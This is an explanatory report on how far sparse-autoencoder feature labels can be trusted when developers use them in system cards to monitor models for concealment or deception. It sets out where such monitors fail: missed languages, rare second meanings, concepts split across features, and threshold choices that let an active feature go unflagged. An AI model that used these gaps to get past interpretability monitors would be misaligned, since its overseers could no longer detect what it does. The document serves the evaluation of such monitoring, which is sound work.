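A label such as "diseases and conditions" does not mention a language, but the feature may work better in some languages than others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one to the other letter by letter, which changes the script but not the words or their meaning.

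Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. A miss is a case where such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
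|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English at layer 53, but only 1.4 times at layer 16. Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds, because choosing features that already fired in English and Russian gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, and at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model saw most in training.

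Some misses occur on sentences that don't contain the labelled concept, so they aren't failures to detect it. Karne read 60 misses and judged that 92% of the labels fit their features' top examples at least partly, but found the labelled concept, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had still fired on the sentence in English and Russian, so the label was already incomplete before anyone tested it in Serbian.

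The test also used only the activation on each sentence's last token, so a feature that fired on a skier's name in the middle of a sentence but not on the last token would count as a miss. A monitor that uses the highest activation in a transcript could have a lower miss rate.

Low miss rates can also be misleading, because a feature that fires on almost everything will seldom miss a translation. At layer 16, the features also fired on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53. A developer who tests a monitor in several languages should therefore report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in each.

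### Three faults that look alike

If a feature does not activate on a text that fits its label, there are three likely explanations. The label may be bad, the feature may have no meaning that anyone could describe, or the feature may respond to the right concept but unreliably. A better label fixes only the first problem.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the third problem by leaving labels out of the test. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts on which a feature fires and asked for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

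They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. These figures don't match Parkhamchuk and Payne's description of the study as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features.

To check the test, human raters compared new texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. This supports the test, because the features did seem to miss texts that they should have activated on.

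The 6% figure may be too low for safety features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. Together, these rules removed 79% of the features sampled from the SAE. A feature for concealment could easily be rare and depend on a long context.

Labels seem to add errors of their own. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the prompt in early experiments, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to labels that were too general.

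In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for features with no describable meaning. Three interpretability researchers each sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, using an interface that showed activating examples beside labels from three explainers. They classed 45% to 51% as "well-explained" and 43% to 46% as "noisy", meaning that the activating examples had no coherent pattern. Only 5% to 9% had examples that shared a pattern the labels had missed.

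These percentages are rough. Each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had sorted with help from a language model. The average F1 across categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own judgments, but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The "noisy" category may also include features with several distinct meanings.

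The low share of missed patterns is hard to reconcile with the results of He and colleagues, who nearly doubled the hit rate on Gemma 2 9B just by changing the explainer. The results probably differ because the tests did. Someone who reads examples of Dart code will see little wrong with the label "coding syntax". It becomes obvious that the label is too broad only when someone writes other kinds of code and the feature doesn't activate.

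Explanation scores did not separate the faults well. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score alone, they classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as "well-explained".

A developer can narrow down the cause with three checks:

| Fault | Do the activating examples share a pattern? | Does the feature fire on new texts like the examples? | Does it fire on texts written from the label? |
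|---|---|---|---|
| Bad label, too broad or wrong | Yes | Usually | Seldom |
| No describable meaning | No | Seldom | Seldom |
| Unreliable feature | Yes | Often not | Often not |

A label that is too narrow can pass all three checks, so the developer also needs to measure label coverage. The faults can occur together. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words.

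If a label is bad, the developer should rewrite it and reconsider any conclusion based on the old one. If a feature has no describable meaning, the developer should not give it a label in a safety argument. If an unreliable feature does not activate, that is weak evidence that the concept was absent, but the feature can still support a claim that the concept was present if its label coverage is high.

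A feature can also be systematically unreliable. One of the researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. If a general deception feature similarly leaves out one kind of deception, checking each feature alone could miss the gap.

### Labels that several features share

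*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that, in a set of 722 features with labels written by people, 82.1% share their label with at least one other feature. This figure is not an error rate, because those labels can all be accurate. The paper argues that an accurate label may still not identify one particular feature.

On average, a label leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it belongs to, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85). Some overlap between labels is expected because the set combines two models and many layers. For example, the features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 layers. The paper predicts that machine-written labels overlap even more, but does not measure this.

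When a developer cites a label such as "strategic manipulation" in several episodes, the firings might come from different features that share the label. Those features might have different error rates, so testing one would not validate the others. A system card should therefore give each feature's number, layer and dictionary as well as its label.

### What carries over to deployed models

The table collects the main failure rates.

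| Study | Model and sample | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 300 high-scoring neurons | A text fits the label but the neuron is silent | 36% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same neurons | The neuron fires on something outside the label | 50% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | The label fails any of five criteria | 38% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, six layers | A text written from the default label does not trigger the feature | 62–84% |
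| Karne | Gemma 3 27B, features active in English and Russian | The feature is silent on the same sentence in Serbian | 21–30% |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 high-scoring features | The feature fires on at most half of new texts like its examples | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 features | The feature is not "well-explained" | 49–55% |

These numbers may not hold even for another layer of the same model. The default labels for Gemma 2 27B had a hit rate of 38% in one layer and 16% in the other.

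Labels could be wrong less often for a deployed model's safety features. Explainers have improved since these tests, and stronger ones helped in most of the layers He and colleagues studied. Developers may also examine a safety feature more carefully than a random one, as Anthropic did when it used contrastive pairs to find features.

Other differences could make the rates higher. Features were less reliable in larger dictionaries. Their average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. Most of these studies used short passages of ordinary text, while system cards cite features firing in long coding sessions full of commands and tool output.

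The kinds of error are more likely than the error rates to carry over to other models. In both GPT-2 and Gemma, features fired on text that their labels didn't cover. Karne found the same ranking of languages, with Serbian Cyrillic worst, in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A reviewer can reasonably expect some labels in a system card to be too broad, some to miss part of what the feature does, and some features to work less well outside English.

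Only the developer can supply the missing error rate. If a system card names 20 features, the developer should test all 20 labels. For a larger set, it could test a random sample against a standard fixed in advance. Finding no failures in a random sample of 29 labels would give 95% confidence that fewer than one label in ten fails, because a set with a 10% failure rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). This result would not validate any particular label outside the sample, so a conclusion that depends on one feature needs a test of that feature.

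## Look for second meanings and rare activations

Feature 812's top 20 examples were all requests for secrecy, so its label leaves out the contract clauses that activate the feature more weakly. A reviewer who reads only the top examples Anthropic publishes for Mythos Preview's features could miss a second meaning in the same way.

A second meaning can also go unnoticed because it is rare, even if it activates the feature strongly. Examples from the whole activation range will show a meaning that is common but activates the feature weakly. Finding a rare meaning takes a larger sample.

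### What top examples leave out

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects the labels of more than 500 features. They gave the explainer the top examples, a random selection of all activating examples, or the same number from each part of the activation range. They then scored every label on passages that didn't activate the feature and on activating passages from each tenth of the range. The table gives the median scores.

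| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random selection | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The medians barely differ, but the labels lead to different errors. Labels from top examples produced fewer false positives on passages where the feature was inactive but missed more passages where it was active, and their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test that also used only top examples would not reveal this.

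The fault is easy to see when the results are split into tenths of the range. If every request for secrecy activates feature 812 more strongly than any contract clause, the label fits every passage in the top four tenths of its firings and none in the bottom six. A developer can publish these ten results without releasing any text.

Using examples from the whole range can also make a label worse. For one feature, the top examples produced a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. Examples from the whole range produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely above chance. It makes sense to write a label each way and compare them. If they disagree, the reviewer needs the results for each tenth before relying on either.

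Short excerpts can also hide a meaning. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token excerpts and left features that depend on long contexts for future work. In a coding session, a feature might fire on a delete command because of an instruction thousands of tokens earlier, and an excerpt that short would show the command but not the instruction.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The choice of corpus matters as much as the part of the activation range sampled. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.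 Someone who saw only one of these corpora could have written a confident label that missed the other two patterns.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged lists of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of a neuron's top sentences, 82% of the lists of a random direction's top sentences, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Nobody had selected the random directions for having a meaning, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a unit stands for anything in particular.

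Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. They say they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 lists, so the average probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons.

Their main explanation is geometric. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction means anything. In another corpus, the furthest sentences come from a different part of the space.

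Certain words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction, sometimes in only one corpus, so some patterns were not just coincidences of position. A label that is accurate for one kind of text can therefore be useless for another.

These were ordinary neurons in an old model, and SAE features may be less prone to the illusion because they are inactive on most text. But their behaviour still depends on the corpus. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary of 131,000 features, the share that never fired fell from 15% to 1% when they replaced a web-based corpus with the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data. A reviewer should ask whether the corpus behind a label included agent transcripts. If it contained only web pages, the developer has no examples of what the feature does in a terminal session.

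### How many firings to read

If a second meaning accounts for a share s of a feature's firings, the chance that n randomly chosen firings all miss it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − s)ⁿ

| Second meaning's share of firings | Missed by 20 firings | Missed by 40 | Missed by 100 | Firings needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 37% | 299 |
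| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3/s. By the same rule, if someone reads 300 random firings and all of them fit the label, the share that doesn't fit is probably below 1%.

An explainer shown only one example of a second meaning in 300 passages may treat it as noise and leave it out of the label. If the second meaning accounts for 1% of firings, a sample needs about 630 firings for a 95% chance of including at least three examples. The explainer's instructions can make the omission more likely. Paulo and colleagues told their explainer to keep labels short, ignore uninformative examples and not list possible interpretations.

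These figures assume a random draw, and the top examples are far more likely to miss a common meaning in some cases. For feature 812, the 80 strongest firings could all be requests for secrecy, even though 60% of all firings are on contract clauses. Four random firings would have a better than 97% chance of including a clause. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range would also find the clauses, but it doesn't help much with a meaning that is rare throughout the range, because the expected number of examples with that meaning is the same as in a random draw.

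Many features fire so rarely that 300 firings are hard to collect. A feature that fires 20 times in ten million tokens needs a corpus of about 150 million tokens. The extra work is mostly computing time, since a reviewer only needs to read the passages where the feature fires.

A meaning that accounts for only 1% of a feature's firings can still matter, because its share can grow when the texts change. Suppose that on web text, 99 of every 100 firings are on requests for secrecy and one is on a command that deletes temporary files. If coding transcripts contain a hundred times as many of these commands and a tenth as many requests for secrecy, the feature will fire on 100 commands for every 9.9 requests for secrecy, which raises the commands' share of firings from 1% to 91%.

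### Socrates and Los Angeles

A test can miss half of what a feature does if it draws texts at random and reports plain accuracy. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature whose label covers only Socrates, although it fires in mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total.

The feature fires on about one token in 10,000, so it has about a 90% chance of never firing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the sample mentions neither Socrates nor Los Angeles, a scorer using the label "Socrates" will correctly predict no activation on every token. Any other label for something absent from the sample will also get a perfect score. A feature that fires on nearly everything has the opposite problem, because the sample contains no texts without activations that could show a label is wrong.

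Including enough activating texts fixes this problem. If half of the feature's activations are on Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" will fit only the other half, and balanced accuracy will be about 75%. Zhang and Wang cite Paulo and colleagues' on-or-off test when they describe the problem, but that test avoids it by using 100 activating and 100 silent passages. The test still cannot reveal a rare second meaning, because balanced accuracy will be about 99.5% if Los Angeles accounts for only 1% of the activations.

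### How DAME works and what it found

Zhang and Wang propose a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which measures whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires. It gives separate results for the features that contribute most to the SAE's total activation.

1. For each input x, the evaluator calculates every feature's dominance, its share of the total activation: ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|.
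2. The evaluator ranks the features by average dominance, splits the ranking into quarters and samples features from each.
3. For each sampled feature, the evaluator sorts texts into groups with low, medium and high activation.
4. The scorer receives the label and one text from each group, without the activations, and ranks the three texts by expected strength.
5. The feature's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is right. Guessing would score one in six, or about 17%.

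Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and it averaged lower in about 65% of SAEs. The gap varied by SAE design. It was 5.9 percentage points for one common type, while two others had small, statistically insignificant differences in the opposite direction.

The 2.3-point gap is the main evidence for the "hidden polysemanticity" in the paper's title, but it does not measure how many features have several meanings. A feature can also score badly because its label is vague or because its strength follows no pattern that words can describe. The gap is also weak evidence about safety features, because a feature for deception probably activates rarely in ordinary text and so is unlikely to be in the most dominant quarter.

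In a test on 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct label with one that swapped the strong and medium activations. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation in coarse steps did so for 67, and on-or-off scoring did so for at most 22. The test's design favours DAME, because the two labels for each feature differed only in how strongly it fires, not in when.

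DAME can still miss a weak second meaning. Suppose the three groups divide feature 812's 200 firings equally, in order of strength. The high group contains only requests for secrecy, the low group only contract clauses, and the medium group about 80% clauses. A scorer with the label "requests to keep a secret" correctly ranks the requests above the clauses but guesses the order of any two texts of the same kind, so it gets half the questions right.

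Now suppose the label is "requests for secrecy and confidentiality clauses". This label is more complete, but all three texts fit it equally well, so the scorer has to guess the whole order and gets only one question in six right. A developer who chose between the labels by DAME score would pick the other label, which leaves out most of the firings.

Rare second meanings are also hard to detect from the score. If 1% of the texts in each group have a second meaning, only about 3% of questions will include one, so the score can fall by at most about three points.

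### Grouping examples before labelling them

Another approach is to sort a feature's activating examples into groups and label each group separately. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, groups them into five clusters of similar texts, and has a language model label each cluster. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the labels included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

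To score a label, the researchers generated texts that fit it and calculated an AUC for how well the unit's activation separates those texts from ordinary ones.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Existing single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
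| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column has an advantage, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real labels scored 0.85, so clustering did find something in those neurons. Clustering brought no clear improvement for SAE features, the units used in system cards.

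PRISM always produces five labels, even for a unit with one meaning, so the number of labels doesn't show how many meanings a unit has. The researchers instead measure how similar the five labels are. They also warn that labels based on strongly activating examples depend on the corpus and can miss patterns that are rare or absent in it.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, offer a single number for how clearly a unit's examples split into groups. They worked with ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. For each channel, the equivalent of a neuron in such a model, they took the 50 image patches with the highest activations and divided them into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores:

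PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how well separated the clusters are, Q̂ how closely they match the images' categories, and D̂ how clearly each cluster matches one description in words. The researchers compare each score with results from randomised data and rescale it so that 0.5 is chance level. For a channel with no real structure, the three scores multiplied together give about 0.5³, or 0.125.

The index separated real channels from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987 in a late layer and 0.940 in an earlier one. Most channels that split had two or three clusters. In an experiment on ten channels, replacing the most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation, while replacing it with a patch from a different cluster lowered the activation.

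One of the comparisons with randomised data is flawed, at least as Gupta and Kumar describe it. They randomise the data for Ŝ by rotating the vectors for all the patches together. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be as well separated as before, and it is unclear why Ŝ distinguished real channels from rotated ones almost perfectly. The rankings were also unstable. Using 30 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the original order. The researchers acknowledge that the index may miss second meanings at moderate activations because it uses only top patches.

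*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) samples examples from the whole activation range and groups them by what caused the feature to fire. It studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. For each example, it records which earlier features and attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) contributed most to the firing. It then clusters examples that share many contributors.

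In Gemma 2 2B, the average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues interpret the layer 7 figure as clear polysemanticity, although several clusters can share a meaning. One feature in layer 12 had clusters on different subjects, but in all of them it fired on things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words like "the", "this" or "former". Someone looking only at the active words would have found no common pattern.

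The sampling method favours strong firings. It sorts firings into bins by strength and gives each one a weight of 1/n⁰·⁹, where n is the number of firings in its bin. A bin with 1,000 times as many firings as another therefore supplies only about twice as many examples. This helps to find a rare meaning that produces strong firings, but a rare meaning among thousands of weak firings is less likely to appear than in a random draw.

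### The case that most units have few meanings

In late 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the problem is smaller than it looks, even for ordinary neurons. They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. They sorted each neuron's firings into modes, groups in which the neuron does the same job, by tracing what drives it and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

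AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model given only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

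These results mainly concern strong firings. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd (these neurons can take negative values), and that the neurons' descriptions are more precise for stronger firings. They argue that weaker firings can be ignored because they hardly affect the model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

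That is good evidence that weak firings matter little on average, but they could still matter a lot on unusual text. A rise of 2.9% overall could be a rise of 29% on a tenth of the text and none on the rest. The experiment was also on neurons, so it doesn't show how much weak firings of SAE features matter.

Rare firings are a separate problem. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron that also fires, though rarely, for "Tornado". If tornadoes made up 1% of its strong firings, the label "Colorado" could still score about 99.5% in a balanced test against random text. A label can therefore have a high average detection score while missing many rare meanings like this one.

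In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, one of the co-authors, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a *Titanic* neuron activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

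Related secondary meanings like these are reassuring evidence that networks are comprehensible, but they are less reassuring when a safety claim relies on the feature. If a "manipulation" feature also fired weakly on persuasion, negotiation and sales talk, its meanings would all be related, but it would still produce false alarms whenever a model drafted an advertisement.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

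Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another. Their finding is most useful for claims about what a neuron does to the output. A label written from the text that activates the neuron can still be incomplete.

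Neurons chosen with the help of automated descriptions and the passages that activate them most can still be useful for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The choice of test texts remains a weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one original reason for studying model internals was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description can be accurate on ten billion tokens of familiar text without having been tested in such a situation.

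### What this means for a claim that a concept was absent

A developer's report that no concerning feature fired could be wrong even if every feature with a worrying label stayed inactive, because a feature with an innocent label might have a rare second meaning that is concerning. For example, a feature labeled "cleaning up temporary files" could also fire when a model removes evidence, and a search for labels about concealment would miss it.

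When many features are active, some will almost inevitably fire on things their labels leave out. Suppose 200 features are active on a token, and 1% of each feature's firings are on something outside its label. If these errors are independent, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one of the 200 is firing for a reason its label leaves out. Most of these reasons will be harmless, but readers can't tell from the labels which ones are.

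A concept can also be split between features. Zhang and Wang call it "feature sharding" when features fire in different contexts but add nearly the same direction to the model. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When the researchers added each feature's direction at points where neither fired, both directions made the same target word more likely in most of the 18 prompts. If concealment is split this way, a feature for concealment in emails could fail to fire on concealment in code, while a separate feature does fire.

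The developer can look for such related features by comparing decoder directions. Zhang and Wang treat two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, in about a fifth of the pairs with similar directions, the two features fired in largely separate places. An absence claim should therefore cover every feature whose direction is close to the named feature's.

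Calling a feature "absent" also requires a threshold. If Anthropic's 99th-percentile rule is the only test, a feature can be active throughout a transcript without being flagged. Goodfire's results suggest that weak activations often matter little, but that is a reason to report them and argue that they were unimportant rather than call the feature silent.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concludes that an overly broad database query was an accident. To check this more fully, it could list the strongest features on the query's tokens, whatever their labels, and read a few hundred randomly chosen firings of each, including some from coding transcripts.

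## Test labels without seeing the activating examples

Developers have reasons to withhold the texts that activate a feature. Some come from users' conversations, and others from confidential training data. The activating examples for a feature about nerve agents may include instructions for making the agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for not publishing all the information behind its safety work: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training.

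A developer can still show a few examples in a figure, but they are not a representative sample, because they are usually the strongest firings and the developer may have to leave out any that are private or dangerous. If 60% of a feature's firings are in private conversations, a figure that shows only public web pages includes no examples from that majority.

A reviewer can still test the label. How much the test can establish depends on what the developer agrees to do.

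| What the developer provides | Rates the reviewer can estimate | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| The published report only | None | Yes, any reader can |
| Activations on texts the reviewer writes | Hit rate, and false-alarm rate on the kinds of text tested | Yes, on open models |
| Positions where the feature fires in a corpus the reviewer supplies | Hit rate, label coverage and false-alarm rate | Only on open models, where researchers run the model themselves |
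| Counts from staff who classify the withheld examples | Label coverage, and the other two if staff also classify silent passages | No known published case for a safety feature |

### With the report alone

A reviewer should first check whether the label's wording is clear. The label "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" could cover an essay about guilt, a fictional character's apology, or the model's assessment of its own conduct. If two reviewers can't agree on which of ten short texts fit the label, a percentage based on that label will mean little.

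A label's overall accuracy doesn't show how often the feature fires when the label predicts it will, so readers also need separate results for firing and silent passages. If a report states only that a label was right in 95% of tests, on 100 firing and 100 silent passages, there could have been ten errors on either kind. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of all passages, the label's predictions of firing could be right up to 100% of the time if all ten errors were on firing passages, but only about 1% of the time if all ten were on silent ones.

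Finally, readers can check where the test passages came from and which controls the test included. Testing a label on web pages gives little evidence that it holds in a coding session, and a score published without a shuffled-label control may not depend on the label at all.

These checks can weaken a claim, but they can't produce an error rate. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. The paper adds that a fragile claim may still be true. A claim that rests on an untested label and a few top examples is fragile by both criteria.

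### With activations for the reviewer's own texts

In the next arrangement, the reviewer writes texts, and the developer runs them through the model and returns the feature's activation on each token. The developer shares none of its activating examples. Neuronpedia already lets visitors test their own text on its feature pages for open models, but outsiders can't do this for most commercial models. Seth and Sankarapu point out that independent verifiers working under current regulations lack the weights, activations and held-out data needed to check a model's internals, so the developer has to cooperate.

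*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this kind of test can reveal. The researchers used GPT-5 to investigate ten random features in each of four layers of three open models. GPT-5 proposed four descriptions of a feature, wrote a text to test each one, received the feature's activation on that text, and accepted, revised or rejected the description. The researchers compared these descriptions with ones written in Neuronpedia's usual way, from activating examples alone.

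Texts written from the usual descriptions activated the feature between 9% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and layer. The revised descriptions raised this to between 23% and 97%. The figures are rough because they come from ten features per layer, but the revised descriptions did better in all 12 layers.

The usual descriptions looked much better on existing passages than when GPT-5 wrote new texts from them. In the last of the four Qwen3-4B layers, a test on corpus passages barely separated them from the revised descriptions, with scores of 0.65 and 0.67 for predicting activations. When GPT-5 wrote new texts, the success rates were 9% for the usual descriptions and 28% for the revised ones.

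One label in the study was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", so the label was too broad. Another feature, labelled as synchronisation between threads in a program, fired on locking commands in Python, C++ and Java. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door". This supports the label, because a feature that only detected the word "lock" would have fired on that sentence.

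Han and colleagues gave GPT-5 each feature's ten strongest examples at the start. An outside reviewer may not have those examples, but the testing step needs only a label and a way to get activations back. The procedure below could be used for a safety feature in a closed model. Researchers have tried its individual tests on open models, but its arrangements for choosing features and protecting the texts are proposals.

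1. **Choose the features.** The developer lists every feature that the claim relies on, by number, layer and dictionary. The reviewer tests all of them or draws some at random. A developer who chose the features could offer the ones with the best labels.
2. **Fix the threshold for firing.** For a claim that a concept was present, a sensible threshold is the activation in the episode the developer cites. For a claim that it was absent, the threshold should be the level below which the developer called the feature inactive. Choosing after the results are in would let either side move the hit rate.
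3. **Write the texts.** The set should include fitting texts, paraphrases, translations, near-miss texts and unrelated texts.
4. **Keep them secret until the run.** The reviewer shuffles the texts and removes the categories before sending them.
5. **Add a control.** If the system card displays top examples with their activations, the reviewer includes a few of them. The returned values should match the published ones. If they don't, the developer may have run the wrong feature or prepared the text differently.
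6. **Run everything once and count.** Any later texts, written in response to the results, belong in a separate tally.

The reviewer keeps the test texts secret because a developer who saw them in advance could reword the label or adjust the threshold to suit them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people who plan outside access worry about the developer's secrets and often overlook the evaluator's. Before the test, the two sides can exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that change if anyone edits the files. The reviewer can then prove later that the texts stayed the same, and the developer can prove the same about the feature.

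The texts for feature 812, with its label "requests to keep a secret", might look like this.

| Kind of text | Example | Expected | What the opposite result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | "Don't mention the redundancies to anyone yet." | Fires | The label is too broad, or the feature is unreliable |
| Paraphrase | "I'd rather the redundancies didn't come up at lunch." | Fires | The feature depends on the wording |
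| Translation | The first sentence in Serbian | Fires | The feature works less well in that language |
| Near-miss, similar words | "It's no secret that he hates Mondays." | Silent | The feature responds to the word "secret" |
| Near-miss, similar meaning | "Lower your voice, the baby's asleep." | Silent | The label is too narrow |
| Unrelated | A train timetable | Silent | The feature has a second meaning |

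A language model can write most of these texts. He and colleagues asked one for varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that unambiguously match the label. This prompt is reasonable for a first test, but it excludes texts a safety reviewer may need. The length limit excludes the long contexts that some features depend on, the requirement for unambiguous matches excludes borderline cases, and the requirement for natural sentences excludes shell commands.

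It is also hard to get varied test texts just by asking a model for them. In EleutherAI's example, a model given a label about the word "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". It helps to list varieties of the concept first, then write a fixed number of texts for each. For a label about secrecy, the list might include surprises, office politics, medical news and credentials in a code repository.

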